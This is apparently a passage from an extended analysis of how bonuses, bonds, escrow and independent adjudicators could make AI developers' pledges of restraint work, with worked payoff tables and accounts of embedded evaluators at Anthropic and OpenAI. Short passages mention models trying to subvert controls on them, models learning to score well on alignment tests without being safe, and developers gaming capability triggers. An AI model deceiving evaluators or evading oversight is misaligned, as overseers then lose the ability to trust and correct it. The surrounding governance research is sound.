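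## Money at stake: bonuses for signing and bonds against breach

Developers may refuse to sign an assurance contract, and those that sign may break it later. The Hamburg experiment could show only refusals to sign, because its software prevented anyone from breaking a pledge.

A refund bonus, paid to signatories if too few developers sign, makes signing more attractive but has no effect once the pledge is in force. A bond, which a developer forfeits if it breaks the pledge, makes breach more expensive. No frontier developer has publicly adopted either device, and none of their 2026 offers to slow down put money at risk.

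### A contract that pays people when it fails

Tabarrok calls an assurance contract with a refund bonus a "dominant assurance contract". The name comes from game theory, where a dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the other players do.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example. A project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to carry it out if all ten agree to pay $80 each. If anyone refuses, those who agreed pay nothing and receive $5 each.

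If one of the ten expects somebody else to refuse, she gets $5 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. If she expects the other nine to agree, she gains $20 by agreeing, because she pays $80 for something worth $100 to her. She gains nothing by refusing, because her refusal would stop the project. She should therefore agree either way. The same reasoning applies to the other nine, so the project goes ahead and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus.

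In Tabarrok's general version, each person who accepts the contract pays a price *S* if it succeeds and receives a bonus *F* if it fails. It succeeds only if *K* people accept. If everyone must accept, *F* can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of agreeing. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a guarantee of bank deposits. Savers who trust the guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, so the guarantor never has to pay.

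The entrepreneur offers the contract to make a profit. In the example, he could charge each person $99 and keep $190 after costs, though Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards $80.

These results assume that the entrepreneur knows how much the project is worth to each person. Tabarrok also considers a large group whose members privately value the project at amounts spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the project costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to accept and succeeds only half the time, and the bonus has to be roughly as large as the price. AI developers are similarly unsure of one another's views, so a token bonus may not be enough.

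### Five signatures or three

Suppose an outside funder offers each signatory in the five-developer example a bonus of 1 if the pledge fails. The table shows what one developer gets, assuming every developer outside a pledge releases its system.

| Rivals that sign | Five required: sign | Five required: refuse | Three required: sign | Three required: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
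| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

When the pledge requires five signatures, signing is better than not signing in every row. Even if signing costs 0.5, as in the previous section, the bonus leaves a developer 0.5 ahead when the pledge fails, so it no longer needs any confidence that its rivals will sign.

If the pledge needs only three signatures to take effect, a developer is 6 worse off signing than not signing when three or four rivals have signed. The funder pays no bonus in either case because the pledge takes effect, so even a bonus of 100 would leave those two rows unchanged.

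A bonus still makes the three-signature pledge more likely to take effect. A developer that signs alone now collects 1, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which nobody signs. In the remaining equilibria where every developer makes a definite choice, exactly three sign, and each developer would still rather be an outsider. If they can't agree on who stays out, the bonus raises each developer's chance of signing from 31 to 41 percent, calculated as in the previous section, and the chance that the pledge takes effect from 18 to 34 percent. The funder pays about 0.94 on average.

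Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment with similar incentives. A buyer needed several owners to sell their assets, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, groups offered a refund bonus made 35 percent more sales and reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one. The payoffs differed from those in the developer example, so the similar size of the improvement is a coincidence. But the experiment supports the prediction that a bonus can help even when it can't make signing the best choice in every case.

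### What bonuses did in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the earliest experiment on these bonuses. Participants responded broadly as the theory predicted, with some systematic deviations.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a later experiment that was closer to a real fundraising campaign. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew privately what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and could see the total rising. The average project was worth 600 to the group, so it could succeed without everyone contributing. In some campaigns, students who had contributed to a failed project got their money back plus 20 percent. In others, only contributions from the first minute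 earned the bonus.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus bill, over all campaigns | None | 21 | 13 |
| Median time until one person could profitably complete the total | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |

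Both bonuses helped, and the difference in success between them could be due to chance. When students could earn the bonus at any time, they held back their contributions until the last few seconds, and some campaigns narrowly missed the target. Ending the bonus halfway through the campaign removed this reason to wait and cut the total paid in bonuses by about 40 percent. The organisers of a six-month signing period for AI developers could likewise limit the bonus to those that sign in the first three months.

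Even with the early bonus, a third of the campaigns failed, although every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Success rates also fell as students gained experience, because they learned to wait for one another. At Heidelberg, by contrast, groups that could state conditions became better at cooperating over time.

### Who would pay the developers for signing

The entrepreneur in Tabarrok's model risks paying the bonus because he collects the price if the contract succeeds. A pledge of restraint brings its organiser no such income, because the developers contribute by giving up sales or research. Cason and colleagues found that the early bonus could pay for itself if the fundraiser's costs were about 10 percent below the target, but the money for it came from successful campaigns.

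The funder would therefore have to be someone who values the lower risk, such as a government, a philanthropist or perhaps an insurer. The developers cannot easily provide the money themselves. If four of them each put 1 into a pool and the fifth refuses to take part, each of the four only gets its own 1 back.

The amount the funder pays depends on the activation threshold. If all five developers must sign, the bonus needs to cover little more than the cost of signing. At $10 million per developer, the funder would owe at most $40 million, because a failed pledge has at most four signatories. A pledge that needs only three signatures is far more expensive. If the payoff of 6 that a developer gains by releasing represents $2.5 billion, a bonus of 1 is about $417 million per signatory, and the funder's expected total payment is around $390 million.

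Offering a bonus can also convey information. *Signaling Quality* (2025) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it, and reports an experiment that supports this. If a foundation spoke to all five developers and then put $40 million at risk, it would show that it expected them to sign. That evidence might reassure a doubtful board more than the money would.

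But some developers might sign in the hope that the pledge fails. If everyone knows that E will refuse, the other four can sign a pledge that needs five signatures, collect the bonus and look responsible, without expecting to restrain themselves. Their signatures are then weak evidence of their willingness to show restraint, and the funder pays the bonuses again each time the organisers attempt a pledge. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar worry about people who pledge only for the bonus and might even sabotage the contract.

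A large bonus makes sabotage more tempting. In the example, the five developers get 50 between them if the pledge succeeds. If each signatory's bonus were above 12.5, they would do better if one refused to sign and all five shared the other four's bonuses. A theorem by Zubrickas sets a similar limit for fundraising in which people choose how much to offer. As *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) states it, there is no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice once the total bonus exceeds the project's net benefit. When the offers only just reach the target, at least one person would gain by offering slightly less, making the project fail and taking a share of the bonus.

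The most sensible use of a refund bonus is therefore a modest one, such as repaying the legal and staff costs of developers that prepare in good faith for a pledge that needs all of them to join. It would have little effect on a company that objects to the restraint itself.

### How large a bond has to be

Once a pledge is in force, a bond can remove a signatory's incentive to break it. Let *g* be the signatory's gain from breach, *D* the bond, and *p* the chance that others detect the breach and the signatory forfeits the bond. The expected net gain from breach is *g* − *pD*, so the bond must be at least *g*/*p*.

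In the five-developer example, a developer gains 6 by breaching its pledge. If a breach carries a one-half chance of losing the bond, a bond of 12 leaves the developer indifferent between keeping the pledge and breaching it, so the bond should be slightly larger than 12.

The same rule applies to dollar amounts. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion in three months, and releasing early would raise its revenue by 20 percent for those three months, a gain of $2.5 billion. If a breach carries a one-half chance of forfeiting the bond, the developer should post a bond of $5 billion.

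| Chance of detection and forfeiture | Bond in the five-developer example | Bond for the $50 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | $2.5 billion |
| 75% | 8 | $3.3 billion |
| 50% | 12 | $5 billion |
| 25% | 24 | $10 billion |
| 10% | 60 | $25 billion |

A pledge about public releases belongs near the top of the table, and one about internal use much further down. At a 10 percent chance of forfeiture, the bond is half a year's revenue. Better monitoring therefore allows a smaller bond, and raising the chance of forfeiture from 10 to 50 percent reduces it by $20 billion.

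The dollar calculation counts all the extra revenue as gain. If serving the new customers cost half of that revenue, a bond of $2.5 billion would be enough at even odds. The bond can also be smaller if a breach frees the other signatories to release their own systems, because the offender then keeps its advantage for less time.

A bond set as a fixed share of revenue may be too small to deter minor developers from breach. The $5 billion bond is 10 percent of annual revenue, and the same share would be $500 million for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion. But that company might double its revenue for three months with a striking release, gaining $1.25 billion. It would need a bond of $2.5 billion, half its annual revenue, which it might not be able to raise.

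A bond also costs a developer money even if it is never forfeited. If a company puts $5 billion in an escrow account that pays 4 percent a year, and could have earned 15 percent by investing it in its business, it gives up $550 million a year. The money has to stay in escrow until any breach would probably have been discovered. If secret internal use takes six months to discover, a one-year pledge needs an 18-month bond.

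### Deposits that start with the pledge

A developer would be reluctant to deposit $5 billion before its rivals did. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a mechanism that avoids this problem. Every participant is asked to pay a deposit before deciding whether to contribute. If everyone pays, each participant gets its deposit back as soon as it contributes its agreed share, and loses it otherwise. If anyone does not pay, all the deposits are returned and the participants decide whether to contribute with no deposit at stake.

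With a deposit of 7 in the five-developer example, a developer that releases after all five have paid loses 7 to gain 6, so it holds back whatever the others do. Each developer can therefore expect 10 if everyone pays. If somebody doesn't pay, it gets its money back and ends up with 0, as it would have anyway. The mechanism is both an assurance contract and a bond. But unlike a one-time contribution, restraint continues throughout the pledge, so the deposits would have to stay in place until the pledge ends or be returned in instalments.

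*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) reports a laboratory test of a similar scheme. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, those who then kept their promise got the deposit back. Later modelling work on AI cites the study as evidence that commitments promote cooperation. In another experiment, modelled on environmental treaties, deposits due at ratification raised contributions even when participants were unsure how much they would benefit.

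The organisers of a laboratory experiment can see who has contributed, so the chance that a participant who breaks the agreement will forfeit the deposit is close to 100 percent. For AI developers, that chance could be far lower. Deposits would still make penalties more credible. McEvoy, in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter and also credible, meaning that somebody will actually impose it. A neutral party can do this more easily if it already holds the money than if it must collect a fine from an unwilling company.

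### A lead worth more than the bond

The $5 billion bond is large enough only if early release brings just three months of extra sales. If it also brings a 5 percent chance of a permanent lead over rivals, worth $1 trillion, the expected gain rises from $2.5 billion to $52.5 billion. With even odds of forfeiture, the bond would then have to be $105 billion, more than two years of the developer's revenue.

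Raising the bond to $10 billion barely helps. The expected loss from breach is then $5 billion, which offsets only the extra sales and a 1 in 400 chance of the trillion-dollar lead. Any developer that thinks its chance is better than that would still gain by breaking the pledge. A company with such a lead might also not mind losing $10 billion.

Reducing the prize would deter breach more than raising the bond would. The Windfall Clause is a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing a large part of any enormous profits with society. If a developer had to give away 90 percent of the trillion-dollar prize, its expected gain from breach would fall to $7.5 billion, and a $15 billion bond would be enough to deter it. This assumes the developer couldn't also escape the sharing agreement once it was ahead.

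Bonds are therefore better suited to restraint that costs a known amount of revenue, such as a three-month delay to a product. They are weakest at deterring secret work on systems that can speed up AI research, where developers have the most to gain and rivals are least likely to notice.

### Penalties in speed, shares and computing power

A penalty can also take away a developer's lead. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize worth far more than their income along the way. In the main examples, the prize comes to 100 for each round of the race, while the two developers share a market worth 4 per round. A developer that ignores safety saves money and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

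Before they race, the two developers can commit to safety, but the commitment binds only if both accept. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. In one case, the offender's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. With these speeds, if the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness tends to spread. Voluntary commitments with penalties made unsafe development much less common over a large part of this range. When punishing an offender harmed the punisher too much, some developers signed and then cheated.

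When the chance of disaster was below 33 percent, most developers in the model refused to commit and raced. Han and colleagues count this as a success because developers earn more by taking such risks, and a penalty for all unsafe work would have held them back. But a modeled disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If it also harmed rivals and the public, as the break-in at Hugging Face harmed another company, a 30 percent risk would be much harder to accept, and leaving developers free to refuse would be a weakness of the scheme.

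It is also unclear who could slow down a real AI company. An earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), suggests reporting a company's misconduct to the authorities and the media, or refusing to collaborate with it. Neither measure would reliably cut the company's speed by two thirds.

Pledged computing power could come closer than a cash bond to offsetting the gain from a breach. If progress is proportional to computing power, a developer that loses a quarter of its capacity for a year falls three months behind. If a breach would put it three months ahead and had an even chance of leading to forfeiture, the developer would have to pledge half its capacity for a year to cancel the expected gain. An escrow agent would need control of the chips or of the developer's rental contracts for them,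 and chips lose value quickly. Giving forfeited capacity to rivals would help them race, so it would be better to switch it off or use it for safety research.

Shares have a different attraction, because their value rises with the company's. For a developer worth $500 billion, staking 1 percent of its shares would be enough to deter a breach that gained it $2.5 billion, if the chance of forfeiture were even. But if breaking the pledge would double the company's value, its owners would have to stake every share they had, and at the same odds they would still only be indifferent. Shares also carry votes, so forfeiture could give an outsider a say in how the company is run.

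### Whether a court would enforce the bond

Courts in common-law countries generally refuse to enforce a contract term that exists to punish breach. In the United States, the parties can usually fix damages in advance, but the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. English law has been more flexible since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi*, which allows a sum that protects a legitimate interest in performance unless it is out of all proportion to that interest.

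The size of the bond is based on the offender's gain, but an American court would look mainly at the other parties' loss. If the developer's extra $2.5 billion comes entirely from its rivals' customers, the rivals lose $2.5 billion in sales. A $5 billion bond is twice that because it also makes up for undetected breaches, and the offender could argue that the amount above the rivals' loss is a penalty.

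The signatories would have a better case if the court also counted the increase in danger. In the five-developer example, each of the four rivals loses 4 from a breach, or 16 in total, which is more than the bond of 12. But the bond has to exceed 16 if the chance of forfeiture is below 37.5 percent. Contracts that are hard to monitor need the largest bonds, so they are also the most exposed to this challenge. It would also be very difficult to prove in court what a small increase in the risk of catastrophe is worth.

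Careful drafting might help a bond survive a legal challenge. The contract could record how the parties estimated their losses, or return the money in instalments as a reward for each month of compliance. However, a judge may look past the wording to what the term does. Holding the money in escrow gives the other signatories a practical advantage, because a party that breaches the pledge has to sue to recover its money. The bond would still fail if the pledge itself were void under competition law.

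### Who holds the money and who receives it

A bank or similar institution that no signatory controls should hold the money. It would pay out when the adjudicator declares a breach, without judging the matter itself. A developer that only promised to pay later could delay, or spend the money first. A smart contract could release the funds automatically once the adjudicator had ruled.

Paying the forfeited bond to the other signatories would compensate them and give them a reason to watch for breaches, but it would also give them a reason to make false accusations. If four rivals shared a $5 billion bond, each would get $1.25 billion. An accusation, true or false, that cost one of them $20 million to pursue would then be worth making if it had more than a 1.6 percent chance of success.

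One way to deter false accusations is to make accusers lodge a smaller bond of their own. If a false accusation has a 5 percent chance of success, it is worth $62.5 million on average to the rival that makes it. A $70 million deposit, lost if the accusation fails, would turn that average gain into a loss. A rival with solid evidence and an even chance of success would still have a strong incentive to come forward.

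Another option is to send the forfeited bond to a public treasury or a fund for safety research. Rivals would then have less to gain from a false accusation, though they might still benefit from a competitor losing $5 billion. They would also have less reason to pay for an investigation of a real breach, so the contract might need to reimburse a successful accuser's costs. The adjudicator should never receive any of the money.

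A developer that keeps its pledge may still forfeit its bond by mistake. If the chance of this is *q*, keeping the pledge has an expected cost of *qD*, and the smallest bond that deters breach rises from *g*/*p* to *g*/(*p* − *q*). With *g* = 6, *p* = 50 percent and *q* = 10 percent, the bond is 15 instead of 12, and an honest developer expects to lose 1.5 of the 10 it gets from mutual restraint. If *q* is 30 percent, the bond is 30 and the expected loss is 9. If *q* is above about 31 percent, the expected loss on a bond large enough to deter breach is more than 10, so an honest developer would do better not to sign.

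## Who declares that the condition has been met

How often a developer loses its bond by mistake, or keeps it after breaking the pledge, depends largely on the adjudicator.

### Four decisions

An adjudicator may have to make four decisions over the life of a pledge, and each needs different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that goes in | Decision that comes out | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
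| Enough developers have signed | Signatures, proof that each signer can bind the company, and market shares if the threshold uses them | The pledge takes effect on a stated date, or lapses | A law firm or bank |
| A dangerous capability has appeared | Test results, incident reports and expert opinion | Stated activities stop, at one developer or at all of them | An auditor that all signatories share, or a regulator |
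| A signatory has broken the pledge | Evaluators' reports, company records, whistleblowers' accounts and the accused developer's reply | Breach or no breach, which may cost the developer its bond and free the others | A panel of arbitrators, or a regulator |
| Restraint may end | New test results and evidence that safeguards work | Restraint ends, continues, or ends for some activities only | The shared auditor, or a regulator |

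The first decision is mostly clerical, while the other three require judgement and usually access to a company's systems. The four decisions can be split among several bodies. For example, the evaluators who report a breach should not also rule on it, because they would be judging their own work.

If the adjudicator wrongly finds a dangerous capability in the second decision, developers hold back unnecessarily, but wrongly finding a breach in the third may release everyone from a pledge that all of them were keeping.

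### Keeping signatures secret until there are enough

Suppose each developer signs the same text and deposits it with a law firm, which must not reveal who has signed or how many have. If enough signatures arrive before a deadline, the firm sends every signatory the full set on the same day, so each can check the count before its obligations begin. If too few arrive, the firm destroys them and announces only that the pledge failed.

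This form of escrow protects a developer whose offer to hold back never takes effect. If the developer had signed publicly, customers might have moved to a rival that seemed less likely to delay its next model, and investors might have sold their shares. Secrecy also protects individual employees, such as those in the proposed researchers' walkout, from dismissal.

Secrecy also changes the bargaining. Suppose a pledge in the five-developer example needs four signatures and E is the last to decide. If E can see that the other four have signed, it refuses and gets 16 instead of 10. If it can see that only three have signed, it knows that the pledge depends on it and can demand easier terms. If it can't see who has signed, it should sign when it thinks exactly three others are more likely to have signed than all four. Secrecy will therefore sometimes lead E to sign when it would otherwise have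 refused, and sometimes to refuse when the pledge needed its signature.

The law firm could also collect each developer's condition and run the elimination procedure in private. A developer willing to hold back with only two partners would then not have to reveal that to its rivals.

But secrecy also protects developers that refuse. If a pledge needs all five developers to sign and one refuses, the public can't tell which one, although the other four could work it out by telling each other that they signed. Organisers who want to put pressure on holdouts could publish the number of signatures without the names, but undecided developers would then know whether their signatures were still needed.

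### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a plan that covers the other three decisions. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
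3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. They also restrict access to any they have already released.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

The third step is the main difference between coordinated pausing and a company policy with its own capability thresholds, because a failed test at one company stops its rivals too. If frontier developers had already adopted coordinated pausing by August 2026, OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber capabilities might have obliged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to pause any similar models, and OpenAI would have lost less ground to them by stopping.

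Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
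| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest scheme to start, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with one another, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Each developer could instead sign a contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four developers founded in 2023.

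With a mutual auditor, every developer authorises the same organisation to test its models and to tell the other developers when one fails, and promises to resume paused work only with its permission. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. In the long run, they want the law to require pausing, so that a democratic institution takes part in the decision. They expect such a law to take time and warn that developers may lobby to weaken it.

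They acknowledge that no evidence yet shows the plan would work, and they leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which other models count as "similar". If only the models most closely related to Astra counted, a rival with a different design could continue. A broader definition would also stop models that pose no such danger.

A developer could also train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or break a pausing agreement and pay the penalty. A single developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. Even full compliance might not slow progress for long, because some safety research also makes models more capable, and companies could save up improvements during a pause and release them all at once.

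Developers might trigger pauses dishonestly too. A company that is behind might want time to catch up, and one that is ahead might want to hold up its competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and whistleblower protection as safeguards. With a mutual auditor, a company would also have to deceive the auditor, which is harder than misreporting its own test.

### The evaluators at Anthropic

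AI developers have no shared auditor, but since the autumn of 2026 two frontier developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei wrote in September that such evaluators were "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

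METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

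The speed of AI progress also helps determine whether Anthropic's own promises of delay apply. A rival could not see most of the evidence, so it would have to trust METR's conclusion to know whether they do. A pledge could still work this way, because an adjudicator only has to tell the signatories whether a condition holds, and a yes or no reveals very little that would help them compete.

### The assessors at OpenAI

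After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI as well. The arrangement that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.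 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

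METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but concludes it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

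Funding also affects how freely an evaluator can deliver bad news. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less afraid of losing access to any one company. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more delicate. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

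### Whether these evaluators could judge a pledge

None of these evaluators is publicly known to have the power to start or end restraint, either at the company it evaluates or at another. METR comes closest to being a mutual auditor because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but if it found a dangerous capability at one, the other would have no duty to act.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions checking compliance with future pacing commitments as a possible later use of embedded evaluators. It recommends that evaluators maintain a continuous presence, report in detail at least every quarter, and be able to take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board and, as a last resort, to the government. A mutual pledge would also need a way for them to report concerns to the other signatories.

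Evaluators would need a fast way to notify the adjudicator. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the finding is that a signatory has secretly resumed training, a delay lets it extend its lead while its rivals still think it is holding back. The contract could let evaluators notify the adjudicator immediately and publish their report later.

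The evaluators are also in a weaker position than inspectors in older industries, which Charnock and colleagues cite as precedents. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident inspectors from the regulator. American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a federal inspector is present, so an inspector can stop production there by leaving, whereas Anthropic could carry on as before if METR's staff left.

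Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the six evaluators started. He argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and that METR had too few staff and too little independence. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He wrote that an accountant that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

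A contract could answer the first part of his objection by forbidding any signatory to dismiss the adjudicator, or restrict its access, without the consent of the others. Independence is harder to secure because every signatory must accept the same adjudicator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. A developer that shares their concern may refuse to let those evaluators decide whether it can train its next model. To address this, five signatories could each strike one name from a list of eight, leaving at least three people to form a panel.

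### How often a false alarm would end a pledge

Suppose five developers have signed a one-year pledge and an evaluator checks each of them every month. Each time it checks a compliant developer, the evaluator has a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach. If all five comply, the chance that the year's 60 checks produce no false alarms is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. A pledge that dissolves at the first reported breach therefore has about a 70 percent chance of dissolving within the year even if nobody breaks it, and about an even chance of dissolving within seven months.

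The pledge could instead dissolve only if two evaluators independently make the same report about the same developer in the same month. If each makes a false report in 2 percent of checks, the chance that both do so in one check is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, and the chance that this happens over 60 checks is about 2.4 percent. A single evaluator would have to make a false report in only about one check in 1,200 to keep the chance of wrongful dissolution even to 5 percent.

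The second report helps this much only if the two evaluators are independent. If both rely on the same company records, an error there will mislead both. Suppose the second evaluator repeats half of the first one's false alarms for this reason. The chance of two false reports in one check is then about 1 percent, and the chance that the pledge wrongly dissolves within the year rises to 45 percent. A second organisation is therefore of little use unless it gathers its own evidence.

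Some false reports may also be deliberate. A signatory that regrets the pledge would benefit from a finding that another signatory has broken it, since that would release it from its own commitment. The adjudicator should treat a rival's accusation as a reason to investigate and never count it as one of the two reports.

### Missed breaches

A rule that reduces false alarms also misses more real breaches. Suppose a developer secretly breaks the pledge for three months, and each evaluator has a 50% chance of noticing each month. The next table compares four rules, assuming the evaluators' successes and mistakes are independent.

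| Rule for finding a breach | Chance of a wrongful finding in a year | Chance of catching a three-month breach |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator reports it | 70% | 88% |
| Either of two evaluators reports it | 91% | 98% |
| Both of two evaluators report it in the same month | 2.4% | 58% |
| One reports it, and a deeper investigation confirms it | 2.4% | 83% |

Requiring two matching reports nearly eliminates wrongful findings, but a developer that cheats then has a 42 percent chance of escaping. The bond would therefore have to be about 50 percent larger than under the first rule.

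The last row assumes that a first report leads to a special investigation with wider access, which confirms 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly confirms 2 percent of false alarms. This two-stage process catches cheats almost as well as a single evaluator does and protects honest developers far better. The signatories would have to accept some unnecessary investigations, since a year of checks produces 1.2 false first reports on average.

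An investigation also takes time, during which an offender keeps its advantage. With a pledge about releases, the others can probably wait a few weeks, since a lone release in the earlier example benefited the developer only if the others took more than seven and a half months to respond. If the breach is secret use of a model to speed up AI research, the offender may gain much more each week. The contract could require the accused developer to stop the disputed activity during the investigation. An innocent company would lose those weeks, but the pledge would stay in force.

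The balance between the two errors is different for decisions about dangerous capabilities. A false alarm makes the signatories pause temporarily, while a missed danger could lead to a catastrophe. It may make sense to start a short pause after one failed test and require stronger evidence to extend it. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also warn against missing dangerous models and do not settle how to balance the two. The risk of a needless pause also grows with the number of developers. If each of five developers had a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a yearly test, the group would have a 23 percent chance of at least one needless pause.

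### Fixed triggers or judgement

A fixed trigger is a fact that anyone with access can check, such as a release date, a signature or a test score. It leaves little room for argument or favouritism, and developers know in advance what will stop them. But developers can aim just below it. If a pause begins when a model completes 15 of 20 hacking tasks, a company has a strong incentive to produce a model that completes 14. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some tests secret and involving human testers at several stages, so that a company can't easily train a model to pass.

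Relying on judgement makes it possible to consider facts that no score captures, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides. Alaga and Schuett think whoever ends a pause will need discretion, but they doubt that developers will risk billions of dollars on an auditor's subjective view. They expect a company to agree only if it trusts the auditor, finds the tests sufficiently objective and sees its main competitors sign too.

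The science doesn't yet support a purely fixed rule for the most serious dangers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model has learned to do well on such tests. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before there is any standard to verify against. The evaluators at Anthropic had the same difficulty, as much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and the company's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

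A pledge can use both fixed triggers and a panel. Fixed triggers work well for counting signatures and for identifying breaches that leave a clear record, such as a public release before an agreed date. For capabilities, a test score could automatically start a two-week pause, and a panel could then decide whether to extend it. If the panel could also start a pause based on other evidence, a developer would gain less by scoring just below the threshold. If a panel has three members who are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time.

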